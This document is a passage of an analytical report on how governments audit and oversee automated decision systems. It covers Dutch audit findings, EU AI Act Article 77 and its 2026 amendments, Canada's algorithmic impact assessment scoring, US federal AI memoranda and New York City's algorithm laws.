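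The government later explained that the software checks the size and position of the head, partly from contrasts between pixels, and that an official makes the final decision. If the official accepts a photograph against the software's advice, the government keeps the photograph and the official's explanation for 16 years. Like records of overrides of Australia's aged care tool, these records could point an auditor to bias without the supplier's code, if they showed that officials overrode the software more often for one group. They would not reveal cases in which officials wrongly turned people away on the software's advice.

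### What the three passes established

The auditors passed an algorithm if the organisation had taken measures against the main risks in the framework. They did not publish an error rate for any of the nine algorithms, so citizens cannot tell from a pass how often an algorithm is wrong.

The Benefits Intelligence Agency's algorithm compares files from different public bodies and alerts a municipality if, for example, somebody's records seem inconsistent with a welfare payment. It passed the audit in May 2022. Five months later, a parliamentary committee asked how often municipalities acted on the alerts and how often the alerts were correct. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), the record of the government's answers, there were no figures on either.

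The driver testing agency also passed, but it regularly samples its algorithm's decisions, and the government said that these samples had shown no faults. The two agencies received the same result, although only one had evidence that its algorithm gave the right answers. A published error rate beside each pass would have shown parliament the difference.

In the Covid support scheme, the auditors found that the Enterprise Agency had used experience from earlier rounds to improve its risk model, but had not analysed the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received. The agency therefore could not tell whether the model led to the right approvals and refusals.

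### How ministers responded

The state secretary for digitalisation, Alexandra van Huffelen (2022), promised to go through the findings with each organisation. She had asked the ministries' chief information officers and privacy officers whether the six algorithms could stay in use while the organisations fixed them, and she accepted the officers' assurance that the risks were under control for the time being.

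The organisations that gave that assurance had just failed an audit of their controls. The assurance seems especially hard to justify for the photograph checker, because the National Office for Identity Data could not establish what the software was doing. The audit office could only publish its disagreement.

Some organisations disputed the findings. The Netherlands Court of Audit described the reactions of the police and the migration directorate as particularly worrying and wanted the responsible minister to make them deal with the risks. In October 2022, the justice minister denied that the police were resisting. The auditors had rated 23 of the police's safeguards as effective, and most of the others existed but had not been properly documented. Readers could not see this in the published report because it covered nine algorithms together.

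The minister had a point, because an undocumented test is a less serious problem than no test. But an auditor cannot count a check that left no evidence, and the police would also struggle to rely on one in court.

The ministry also asked why the office considered the migration directorate's algorithm high-risk or open to bias, since the ministry saw it as a simple search function. A simple search can still work less well for some people, for example if their names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet. If it misses an earlier registration, an official may treat the person as a newcomer. The ministry accepted that outsourcing the software did not remove its responsibility, and promised to assess the algorithm's impact.

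Most of the October answers concerned work still to be done. The police were listing possible measures, the social affairs ministry was discussing how to learn more about the welfare alerts, and the government was writing a common framework for using algorithms, which appeared in June 2023. The office had promised to follow up its recommendations, but there appears to be no published retest of all six algorithms. Without one, parliament cannot tell whether the organisations fixed the faults.

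### The 2024 survey and later work

The office has continued to examine algorithms in its annual audits of ministries, and by 2024 had done so at the justice, social affairs, defence and infrastructure ministries. It also surveyed AI, by which it meant learned models, much more widely. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that 70 organisations had used or tried 433 such systems. For 35% of the systems in use, the organisations did not know whether the system was performing as expected.

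Only 22 of the 433 systems (5%) were in the public algorithm register. Some of this gap is to be expected, because the total included 167 experiments and 141 systems that organisations had abandoned, and not every system had to be registered. But even if all 22 were among the 120 systems in use, the register would have covered only 18% of those.

Organisations had weighed the risks of 132 of the 287 systems that they were using or testing. They had not done so for 81, and did not know whether they had for the other 74. They classified 30 systems as high-risk under the EU's AI Act and 155 as minimal-risk. The full Dutch version of the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024) reports that three organisations each put fingerprint-comparison software in a different risk category. Some of this variation may be legitimate, because the category depends on how an organisation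 uses the software. But organisations also have a reason to choose a low category, since high-risk systems must meet much stricter requirements.

The survey covered many more systems than the 2022 audit but established less about each one. The organisations described their own systems, and the office did not check whether their answers were correct or complete. The survey also left out rules-based systems, so it would have excluded most of the nine algorithms in the 2022 audit, including the decision trees for pensions and housing benefit.

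Parliament's digital affairs committee sent the government questions about the survey and had the answers by 8 November 2024, about three weeks after the survey's publication (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2024). A private auditor working for a ministry has no comparable way to make a minister respond.

In January 2025, the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) reported that the government had started using cloud services without properly considering the risks, according to its *ICT and open data*. Its *Verslag van werkzaamheden 2025* lists an audit of errors in disability benefits. An audit office can investigate wrong payments whether a person or a computer caused them, without first deciding whether the system counts as AI.

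### Audit offices in Sweden, the United States and Britain

In *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), the Swedish National Audit Office examined automated decisions on parental benefit, the annual income tax of private individuals and permits for learner drivers. It concluded that automation had made the agencies more efficient, but that they did not control or follow up the automated decisions well enough. The audit started with the decisions rather than the technology, which suits rules-based systems because they make many decisions but would not appear in a survey of AI.

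The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, published an AI accountability framework in 2021 that covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. Much of its later government-wide work on AI has examined agencies' inventories of AI uses. In 2023, it reported that 20 of 23 agencies had listed about 1,200 current or planned uses, and that 15 of those agencies had incomplete or inaccurate entries. The Dutch survey did not include such a check. In July 2025, the office reported that the uses listed by 11 agencies had risen from 571 to 1,110 in a year. Neither figure measures how well the systems work, but auditors need a reliable list to choose which systems to examine.

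Britain's National Audit Office published a framework for reviewing models in 2016, which the Netherlands Court of Audit used as one of its sources. In a 2024 survey, the British office found that 37% of the 87 public bodies that replied were using AI. Its 2023 audit of the Department for Work and Pensions' accounts dealt more directly with individual decisions. The department was using a machine learning model to find possible fraud in requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The auditors reported that the department had only a limited ability to test whether the model treated some groups unfairly.

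The auditors came across this model because fraud and error affect the department's accounts. They could come across other benefit systems in the same way, but they would have less reason to look at software that makes people wait longer without changing government spending.

The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom jointly wrote a guide for auditors, *Auditing machine learning algorithms* (2020). It covers data preparation, model development and daily use, and lists risks and possible tests at each stage. The offices advised that auditors should understand common programming languages and be able to work with the models themselves. Interviews and documents may be enough to establish who can change a system, but not whether a model predicts equally well for different groups.

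### Coverage, mandate and remedies

An audit office can examine only a few algorithms in depth. At nine a year, the Dutch office would need almost ten years to examine the 86 that ministries submitted in 2021, and agencies would change many of them in the meantime. Choosing the riskiest systems helps, but the office can choose only from the systems it knows about. The nine it examined did not include DUO's risk score, which was still in use at the time.

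An audit office's mandate is to check that the government spends money properly and runs its programmes well, so it considers the drawbacks of abandoning an algorithm as well as the harm of using one. The Dutch auditors had originally selected for audit a model that the tax administration used to choose benefit applications for manual checks. The administration had stopped using it in 2020 because it did not meet privacy requirements, and the data protection authority found that its use of nationality was discriminatory. The auditors noted that officials now needed more people to check applications. They made a similar point about a tool for detecting misuse of personal care budgets, which the health minister had halted because it needed a legal basis.

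A court that had found discrimination would be unlikely to give much weight to staff savings. But parliament needs to know the consequences of doing without a system, particularly if officials would then choose cases by instinct. The Dutch office cited evidence that tax officials had judged the risk of fraud by people's nationality and appearance.

No audit of this kind gives an individual a remedy. Suppose a woman was refused housing benefit in 2022 and then read that the benefits department had failed the audit. The auditors found weak control over access to the system, but this does not show that her application was mishandled, so she would still have to object to the decision and prove her own case. If she suspected that somebody had altered the rules, the report would give her a reason to ask for the record of changes, but the department might not have a complete one.

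## Referral from rights bodies to technical regulators in the European Union

The woman who suspected that somebody had altered the housing benefit rules could complain to an ombudsman or an equality body. Either might hear the same suspicion from other claimants, but probably neither employs anyone who can test the software. The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that applies in all 27 member states, lets such bodies ask a technical regulator for a test.

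The AI Act works much like the laws on the safety of toys or lifts. Most of its duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and some fall on the deployer, which uses it. When a welfare agency buys software, the vendor is the provider and the agency is the deployer. An agency that builds its own software is both. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, including those used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as deciding whether people qualify for public benefits. A market surveillance authority in each country enforces the duties and can demand documents, test a system and order the provider to correct or withdraw it.

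Article 77 lets rights bodies, meaning national public bodies that supervise or enforce EU law on fundamental rights, obtain documents about a system. These bodies include data protection authorities, equality bodies and, in some countries, the ombudsman. If the documents are not enough to establish whether somebody has broken the law, the rights body can send the market surveillance authority a reasoned request for a technical test. The authority must organise the test "within a reasonable time" and closely involve the body that asked for it, according to the European Commission's *Article 77*, an online copy of the 2024 wording.

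This division of labour is sensible because an equality body knows which groups the law protects and which comparison would reveal discrimination, and the regulator should have people who can make that comparison. The equality body or a court still makes the legal judgement on the result.

### Access to documents after the 2026 amendments

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced part of Article 77 six days before the original wording was due to take effect on 2 August 2026.

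| Point | 2024 text | Text now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Where the rights body gets documents | By its own request, apparently to the provider or deployer; it only has to inform the market surveillance authority | From the market surveillance authority, which asks the provider or deployer if necessary |
| Systems covered | High-risk uses listed in Annex III | No such limit for documents |
| Material | Documentation created or kept under the Act | Information as well as documentation |
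| Format | Accessible language and format | Accessible language, machine-readable and electronic |
| Time limit for documents | None | "Without undue delay" |
| Cooperation | Notice of each request | A duty on both sides to help each other and exchange information |
| Technical test | On a reasoned request, within a reasonable time | Unchanged |

Under the new text, rights bodies can no longer request the documents directly. An equality body that could have written to a welfare agency now depends on a regulator that may be short of staff or may not exist yet.

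The loss is smaller for bodies with strong powers of their own, because the amendments preserve any right they have under other laws to demand information. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a data protection authority can already order an organisation to hand over information. An ombudsman can usually demand an agency's files, though not always a vendor's. The loss is greatest for an equality body with weak investigative powers.

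Some of the other changes help rights bodies. A provider can decide that a system listed in Annex III poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk. It must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask for the reasons. Now that the Annex III limit is gone, a rights body can probably obtain them too. It still cannot have such a system tested unless the regulator rejects the provider's view, because the right to request testing covers only high-risk systems.

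ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026), a non-profit's blog post, described the amendments as deregulation at the expense of fundamental rights. That is too sweeping for Article 77, where rights bodies lost direct access but gained a wider choice of documents and a regulator that must help them. It better describes the delay to the high-risk duties, which leaves many government systems outside the strictest rules for years.

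### A hypothetical welfare-fraud model in 2028

Suppose a company sells a machine learning model that predicts which benefit recipients are committing fraud. A welfare agency starts using it in January 2028 and sends inspectors to the people with the highest scores. By April, thirty single mothers have complained to the country's equality body about repeated visits.

| Step | What the equality body needs | Where it can stall |
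|---|---|---|
| Use Article 77 | A place on the state's list of rights bodies, and power under national law to look into welfare | The state has not listed it, or its powers cover only employment |
| Find the regulator | A market surveillance authority with staff and legal powers | The state has not appointed one |
| Show that the Act applies | A high-risk AI system | The software only applies written rules, or its use is not on the list |
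| Read the documents | Results for the groups that complained | The documents give only overall results |
| Request a test | Reasons why the documents are not enough | No fixed deadline |
| Act on the result | Power to bring a case or make a finding | The body can only advise |

The third step would exclude many of the systems that have caused trouble. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate an output such as a prediction or decision (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 77*). Software that only carries out rules written by people generally falls outside that definition. Robodebt's averaging and DUO's points for age, education and distance would probably both have fallen outside the Act, so a rights body could not have used Article 77 to have them tested.

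The boundary of what counts as an AI system is not entirely clear, however. The European Union's 2026 amendments include "expert and knowledge-based systems" in a list of technologies for the bodies that certify AI systems. A complicated rules-based system might therefore count if it works out conclusions that nobody spelled out in advance, but a benefit formula would not.

The model in the example is a learned one, but the company could still argue that Annex III does not list its use. The annex covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. This model only chooses whom to inspect, and an official decides about the benefit later. The equality body could answer that an inspection is the first step towards reclaiming money. That seems the better reading, since a person whom the model never selects will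 not lose a benefit because of it, but the regulator has to accept it before organising a test. The exemption for systems that pose no significant risk should not help the company, because it does not apply to systems that profile people.

If the company built its product on its own general-purpose model, such as a large language model, the European Commission's AI Office would normally supervise the company, while the national authority would supervise the welfare agency that uses the product. Testing both the model and how officials apply its scores could therefore require both regulators.

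### Thin documents and a missing deadline

Once the high-risk duties apply, the company must document how it developed and tested the model. As a public body, the welfare agency must assess the system's likely effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The company's documentation and the agency's assessment may still omit information the equality body needs.

Suppose the company reports that its model classified 92% of 10,000 test cases correctly, and that 1,000 of those cases were single parents. The overall figure would still be 92% if the model was right about only 600 of the single parents (60%) and 8,600 of the other 9,000 people (95.6%). The equality body could use this calculation to justify its request for a test. It should also specify the groups, the period and the kind of error that matter, because a regulator with no experience of discrimination law might otherwise repeat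 the company's test and get 92% again.

Evidence can be lost during a delay. The Act requires deployers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Suppose the equality body asks for documents in May 2028, receives them in August and requests a test in September. By then, the agency may have lawfully deleted the logs from February, when inspectors made many of the visits. The equality body should ask the agency to preserve the logs as soon as the complaints arrive.

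Article 77 requires only that the test happen within a "reasonable" time. The 2026 amendments set a firm deadline in a different case. When a national authority asks the AI Office to act on a system the Office supervises, the Office has four months to reply that it will act or explain why not. With a similar rule in Article 77, the equality body would at least know whether to look for help elsewhere, though the test itself might still take months to do properly.

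Testing for ethnic bias is also difficult because the agency may hold no data on ethnicity. The amendments allow providers and deployers to process such sensitive data in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, if other data would not be enough. This provision does not require them to look for bias, and it forbids them to give other parties access to the data, so the regulator's testers could not take a copy. The testers might have to supervise the agency while it made the comparison, or ask a statistics office to link the records, as Statistics Netherlands did for the DUO audit.

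The equality body must also keep the material confidential under the Act's rules. Confidentiality protects the company's trade secrets, but the 30 mothers may receive a conclusion with few of the figures behind it. If the body can bring discrimination cases, it still has to turn the test results into evidence a court will accept.

The market surveillance authority must also contact rights bodies in three situations, according to Digital Austria's *Article 77 AI Act*, a government information page. It must inform them of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, inform and cooperate with them when it identifies a risk to fundamental rights, and consult them about a system that complies with the Act but still endangers people's rights. The duty to consult matters for the fraud model because a company can meet every technical requirement while an agency uses its product in a way that breaks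 equality law.

### The high-risk duties start in December 2027

The amendments postponed the start of the duties for Annex III systems by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The EU attributed the delay mainly to late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities.

European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline the service has since updated. The published standard covers how a provider manages quality. A testing team has little official guidance yet on how large a difference between groups is too large, or how many cases to examine.

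If public authorities are already using a system when the duties begin, its providers and deployers have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless someone significantly changes its design first. If the welfare agency in the example had started using its model in November 2027 instead of January 2028, it could have waited another 32 months to comply.

The extra time also covers other copies of a system. If one agency put a model into service in November 2027, a second agency could install the same unchanged model in 2029 and still have until August 2030. This gives agencies a reason to buy early and then leave the software unchanged, which is bad practice for a fraud model that becomes less accurate as people's circumstances change. Lawyers may well dispute whether retraining a model on new data is a significant change to its design.

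Article 77 has applied since 2 August 2026, but rights bodies can obtain little under it for now because providers do not yet have to produce most of the documents. The rules that determine which systems are high-risk also do not apply until December 2027, which makes a formal test request before then legally doubtful. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any rights body has tried, because Article 77 does not require anyone to announce a request.

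### Many bodies that can ask, few that can test

Member states had to publish their lists of rights bodies by 2 November 2024. Six months later, 25 of the 27 had named a total of 210 bodies, an average of more than eight each, according to the Greek digital rights group Homo Digitalis (2025). The group called the number staggering and questioned whether it reflected how seriously governments took fundamental rights.

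States were slower to appoint their regulators, which they had to do by 2 August 2025. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) reported that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points, a role that the market surveillance authority performs, had entries for only eight countries. By 17 June, according to the tracking site artificialintelligenceact.eu, nine states had designated both a market surveillance authority and the authority that oversees certifiers. Twelve had made some progress, such as proposing a law or appointing one of the two. Six had appointed neither, so a rights body in those countries would have had no regulator to send a request to.

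The difference may arise because naming a rights body takes a government little effort or money, while appointing a regulator that can test software takes legislation, money and specialists. Austria's list includes its Ombudsman Board, the data protection authority and a parliamentary committee on data protection, and other organisations that think they qualify can ask to join. According to Digital Austria, a listed body gains a right to information but no obligation to use it, and no authority outside its existing field. A consumer body, for instance, could not investigate a labour law problem.

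In May 2025, Italy and Hungary were the two countries without a list of fundamental rights bodies (Kroet, 2025, *Italy and Hungary fail to appoint fundamental rights bodies under AI Act*). Later that year, Italy passed a national AI law that gave most market surveillance to its cybersecurity agency. The agency should be able to recruit people who can examine software, but it answers to the prime minister's office, and an equality body might reasonably wonder how hard it would press a ministry whose system had failed a test. The AI Act requires market surveillance authorities to act independently and impartially, which they will have a chance to demonstrate in their first tests of government systems.

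### The Netherlands and Spain

Since January 2023, the Dutch data protection authority has had a department that coordinates the supervision of algorithms. The government gave it €1 million for the first year and planned to raise this to €3.6 million a year by 2026. The department also looks for risks across the economy and helps regulators work together, so only part of the money could pay for tests. Its whole annual budget is less than a tenth of the €61 million that the government set aside in November 2024 to compensate DUO's students, including administration costs.

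In November 2024 the Dutch data protection authority and the Dutch Authority for Digital Infrastructure, an inspectorate for telecoms networks and digital equipment, advised the government on how to divide supervision under the AI Act. They proposed that the data protection authority supervise most Annex III uses, with other regulators responsible for areas such as finance and critical infrastructure. The two authorities would jointly coordinate the system. The inspectorate is used to product rules and technical standards, while the data protection authority has more experience with the harm that software does to people.

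The Dutch data protection authority is also one of the country's rights bodies, so under this plan one of its departments could pass a concern about a benefits model to another without a formal request to a different organisation. That should save time if the authority employs enough testers. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which hears discrimination complaints, would still have to make a formal request and wait behind the authority's own cases.

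Spain instead created a new regulator, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA), by a decree of August 2023, before the EU had agreed the final text of the Act. The agency is based in A Coruña and attached to the ministry for digital transformation. A draft law from March 2025 would give AESIA most of the supervision and put other bodies in charge of sensitive fields such as biometrics, the courts and elections.

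A specialised agency can build a team of testers more easily than a small unit inside a larger regulator, but its mandate is narrower. AESIA already existed when Spain's supreme court observed in 2025 that no independent authority made sure programs like BOSCO worked properly. The court's observation is still correct, because BOSCO applies written rules to decide who gets an electricity discount, and the AI Act probably does not cover it.

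### The EU's own institutions

The European Data Protection Supervisor, not national regulators, supervises the automated systems used by the EU's institutions and agencies. It is an independent authority that already enforces privacy law within these bodies. According to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, the Supervisor is also their market surveillance authority and can fine them under certain conditions.

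The European Ombudsman investigates complaints of maladministration by the same institutions, but it cannot use Article 77 to ask the Supervisor for a test, because the article covers only national bodies. The Ombudsman and the Supervisor can still cooperate voluntarily.

The Ombudsman's office has recruited an AI officer and formed a taskforce on AI. Brussels Signal's *Ombudsman calls for stronger transparency and accountability as EU complaints surge* (2026) describes both as part of an effort to reduce complaints outside the Ombudsman's mandate, so they do not appear to be the beginning of a technical team. AI tools may have contributed to the surge in complaints by directing people to the office when they asked for help with the EU administration.

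In October 2025, a company complained to the European Ombudsman about how an EU agency had evaluated its proposal for EU research funding under the EIC Accelerator programme. The company worried that the outside experts who judged the proposal had used commercial AI systems in a way that made the evaluation unfair, and it wanted clearer rules. The Ombudsman's *How the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency (EISMEA)* (2026) reports that the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no grounds to investigate the evaluation of the company's proposal, because the agency had explained it clearly and reasonably. In February 2026 she opened a wider inquiry into the rules on experts' use of AI and how open the agency was about it. The inquiry also covers the Commission, which had written some of the rules.

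Anjinho put questions to both bodies, sought a meeting and asked to inspect documents. One question in the letter was how the bodies had assessed the risks and opportunities of letting experts use third-party AI systems (Anjinho, 2026). An ombudsman's normal methods, such as these, suit a question about rules and openness, but they would not show whether a chatbot had lowered anybody's score.

On 30 October 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to strengthen accountability and transparency around experts' use of AI, and in particular to keep better records of it (*Ombudswoman asks Commission to improve recording of AI use*, 2026). A technical auditor could do very little without those records. If nobody noted which experts used AI, on which proposals and for what purpose, the auditor could not separate the affected evaluations from the rest.

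The AI Act might not have helped the company much. Annex III covers benefits and services for individual people, and a business applying for a grant does not obviously fit any of its categories. The Ombudsman could still take up the matter, because maladministration does not depend on the kind of software or on whether its use is listed as high-risk.

With good records, an auditor could compare the scores experts gave proposals when they used AI with the scores they gave when they did not. But experts might use AI mainly for long or highly technical proposals, whose scores could differ for other reasons. In a fairer test, two groups of experts would score the same proposals, and only one group could use AI. The Commission could arrange this itself, without waiting for a complaint or a formal request.

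## Technical checks inside government before a system is used

Under the EU's AI Act, a rights body will usually ask for a system to be tested after people have complained. Canada's federal government makes departments check an automated decision system before it affects anybody. The department assesses the risks itself and, for all but the least risky systems, has experts review the project. Courts and ombudsmen still deal with whatever goes wrong afterwards.

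The rules are in the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, has applied to new systems since April 2020. The directive is an instruction to officials, not an Act of Parliament. The current version dates from 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes in this version strengthened the accountability of senior officials and the testing and monitoring of systems.

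The directive applies to any technology, not just AI, that assists or replaces an official's judgement, including rules-based systems. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that a system only has to support a decision to be covered. The directive would probably have covered Robodebt's averaging and DUO's risk score, while the AI Act probably would not have. But the directive applies only to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020, so it excludes older benefit systems, which can be decades old.

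### How the questionnaire produces a level

The department fills in an online questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, when design begins and again before launch. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions, worth up to 169 points, measure risk. Questions about the system's data account for 55 of those points, and questions about its effects on people, such as on their health, rights or income, account for 52. The algorithm accounts for only 15, so a simple formula can score highly if it could do serious harm. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, for example by consulting people or keeping an audit trail.

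If the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points, it takes 15% off its risk score. The level then depends on the risk score as a percentage of 169: up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), 26% to 50% is Level II (moderate), 51% to 75% is Level III (high) and above 75% is Level IV (very high).

Suppose a department is building a system to decide housing grants, and its answers add up to 94 risk points. Without the deduction, the score is

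94 / 169 = 55.6%, which is Level III.

With the deduction, it is

(94 × 0.85) / 169 = 47.3%, which is Level II.

The department needs 62 of the 77 mitigation points to qualify, which would let the computer decide each grant alone. With 61, a human would have to make the final decision. A single point should not matter so much, although it makes sense to reward safeguards. The same could happen to any project with a risk score between 51% and about 58%.

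The treatment of unknown answers is harder to defend. A team that does not know the answer to a question has to select the option with the lowest score. If the housing team lost 10 risk points this way because it knew too little about its data, its score would fall to 84, or 49.7%, and the system would again drop to Level II. A team that investigated its data thoroughly could therefore face stricter duties than one that did not. Giving unknown answers the highest risk score instead would give teams a reason to investigate.

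### What each level requires

The peer review requirements below come from the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. The other rows follow the government's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft that preceded the 2025 amendments. *Responsible AI in the Canadian public sector*, a guide by Button, a company that sells digital services to governments, matches the draft on when a human must be involved but differs on who approves Level II systems.

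| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts and two independent reports |
| Human involvement | The system can decide alone, but staff can override it | As Level I | A human makes the final decision | As Level III |
| Explanation | A general account of the system, published online | Also individual reasons when the department refuses a benefit or service, or takes regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
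| Approval to launch | Assistant deputy minister, a senior civil servant | Assistant deputy minister in the draft; deputy head according to Button | Deputy head, the department's top civil servant | Treasury Board |

The draft would let staff override a system even at Level I, a power that Australia's aged care assessors lack. Departments would also have to record overrides, complaints and unexpected effects and use those records to find faults, and an auditor could start from the same records.

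The individual explanation has to identify the main factors behind the result, such as the weights in a score, and how officials used the result. EC3, a Victorian job applicant who could not find out how an interview tool had scored them, would have learned much more from such an explanation. Like any statement of reasons, though, the explanation may not match what the program did.

Some duties apply at every level. The department must consult its lawyers from the concept stage, test the data and model for bias before launch, monitor the results and tell people how to challenge a decision. Legal and technical checks therefore happen alongside each other, but the lawyers and the project team work for the same department.

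### Who reviews the system, and how closely

The department chooses the reviewers. They can be experts from another part of government, academics, researchers from civil society organisations, contractors or members of an advisory board specified by the Secretariat, the Treasury Board's administrative arm. Reviewers normally need at least five years of relevant experience, either in a technical field or in a field such as ethics or privacy. The guide recommends using several reviewers to cover both kinds of expertise and suggests allowing one to three months for the review.

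Reviewers first check the questionnaire against the project's documents. If they find a discrepancy that could change the answers, they should stop until the department has dealt with it, because the answers set the level that determines the other duties. They then consider matters such as data quality, fairness, privacy and security. Under the guide, they should assess the evidence "without necessarily replicating the outputs" and have access to the model "where possible".

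A review before a system is used can fall well short of a technical audit. The reviewer may read the department's report that the system got 98% of test cases right without re-running any of them or deciding a sample independently. A good reviewer should notice if the department took its test cases from the data it used to build the model, but an error in the department's list of correct answers would be much harder to find from the documents alone.

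Reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest, and the guide counts payment for the review as a possible conflict. It also warns that two departments reviewing each other's systems might be lenient with each other. But the department decides whether it has dealt with a conflict, and a contractor who hopes for more work has a reason to please the client.

The final report separates major issues, which often call for substantial changes before launch, from minor ones. It goes to the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, along with the department's response. The department can reject a recommendation if it gives reasons, but it does not have to publish those reasons. Before launch, the department must publish the questionnaire results and either the review or a plain-language summary. A summary is meant for cases where security, privacy or intellectual property prevents full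 disclosure, and the department must justify using one.

The weakest point is the boundary between Levels I and II. A project that scores 45 risk points, or 26.6%, is Level II and needs a reviewer. If the team did not know the answers to questions worth five of those points, the score would fall to 23.7% and the project would no longer need one. The department's own assessment therefore decides whether an outside expert will check it. The Treasury Board Secretariat oversees compliance and could still notice the mistake, but only if it knew where to look.

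### What departments have published

By August 2024, more than five years after the directive took effect, federal agencies had published only 22 impact assessments, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a non-profit research group. *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, an earlier article by researchers in The Conversation, counted 18.

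These totals look very low for a whole federal government, but calculating a compliance rate would require knowing how many systems needed an assessment. Older systems and those still in testing did not, and some institutions are exempt. Button lists among the exempt institutions the Canada Revenue Agency, one of the country's largest users of automated decision-making software. Button also notes that the directive's own reviews had identified a lack of independent enforcement.

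In late 2025 the government published an early version of a register of its AI systems. It had compiled the register from impact assessments, answers to parliamentary questions and access to information requests, among other sources, which suggests that it had no complete internal list.

Peer review also began with weak rules. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, identified it as one of the directive's problem areas. Before the amendments of April 2023, departments did not have to publish the reviews or complete them by a particular stage, so a department could launch a system before its review was complete and leave any criticism unpublished.

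The Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* says the next review of the directive aimed to "increase and verify" compliance. The review proposed that a senior official in each department approve a summary of how a system met the rules and send it to the secretariat before launch. The secretariat would publish an annual overview. A named official may take more care over a summary they have to sign, but the secretariat would still need to test some systems to check whether the summaries were correct.

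Departments had until 24 June 2026 to bring existing systems into line with the revised directive, according to Button. This should eventually produce more assessments, but the increase would be better evidence of compliance if the register also listed systems that have not been assessed.

### Agency AI officers and waivers in the United States

The US federal government leaves more of the work to each agency. In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21. It instructs agencies to remove bureaucratic barriers to AI, manage the risks of high-impact uses and each appoint a chief AI officer, according to *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's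 rights or safety.

Agencies must test high-impact AI before they use it, assess its likely effects and monitor it afterwards. Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, a law firm's summary, adds that agencies must train staff, allow humans to intervene and offer remedies or appeals to the people affected. If a system does not meet these minimum practices, the agency has to pause it or stop using it.

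The memorandum excludes systems that only follow rules written by people, so an American scheme like Robodebt could start without any of these checks. It also does not bind the states, which run much of the welfare system, so it would not have covered the care budgets in *K.W. v. Armstrong*.

A chief AI officer can waive a minimum practice for a particular system only after concluding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to the budget office and publish it with a justification. An outside overseer can then see which system missed a safeguard and who allowed it.

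The officer's two roles conflict, because someone whose job is to get more AI into use also decides which systems can skip a test. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that a White House fact sheet recast these officers as "change agents and AI advocates". A separate official could grant waivers at little extra cost, since agencies should need few of them.

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document their compliance, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. A complete file would show that an agency had followed the process, but the memorandum does not require anyone outside the agency to repeat its tests. A low number of published waivers would also be hard to interpret, because an agency that failed to classify a system as high-impact would not need a waiver for it. Congress's auditors had found mistakes or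 gaps in most agencies' lists of AI uses in 2023, so the lists may not help identify what the agencies left out.

### New York City's third attempt

New York City started with even less information about its own systems. In December 2017 the city council passed a law creating a task force on the algorithms that city agencies used. James Vacca, the council member behind the law, complained that the public was uninformed about these tools, according to Government Technology's *Could New York City's AI Transparency Bill Be a Model*. His original bill would have made agencies publish source code and let people run their own data through it, but the council replaced these requirements with the task force.

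The law gave the task force no power to make agencies hand anything over. It reported in 2019 without getting details of the systems it was supposed to study, so it could make general recommendations but not determine whether any of the systems worked. Some of its members had the technical skill to examine software, and requiring agencies to answer their questions would have helped them more than further expertise.

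The council then required agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year, under Local Law 35 of 2022. An agency has to give the tool's name and purpose, the data it uses, how officials use the results and whether a vendor was involved. It does not have to report an error rate. The council later said that agencies had complied inconsistently, according to Government Technology.

On 25 November 2025 the New York City Council unanimously passed the GUARD Act, a package of bills that would create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. City & State (2025), a New York politics magazine, called the package at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city's algorithms. The office would assess the tools agencies use, make rules for buying and using them, and publish a list of those it had reviewed. According to the New York City Council (2025), one of the bills would have the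 office set basic standards for AI that affects the public.

After the council passes a bill, the mayor has 30 days under the city charter to sign or veto it, and it becomes law if the mayor does neither. Two thirds of the council can override a veto, so a package passed unanimously was very likely to take effect. The city would then have to appoint a director, hire people who can test software and get the agencies to cooperate.

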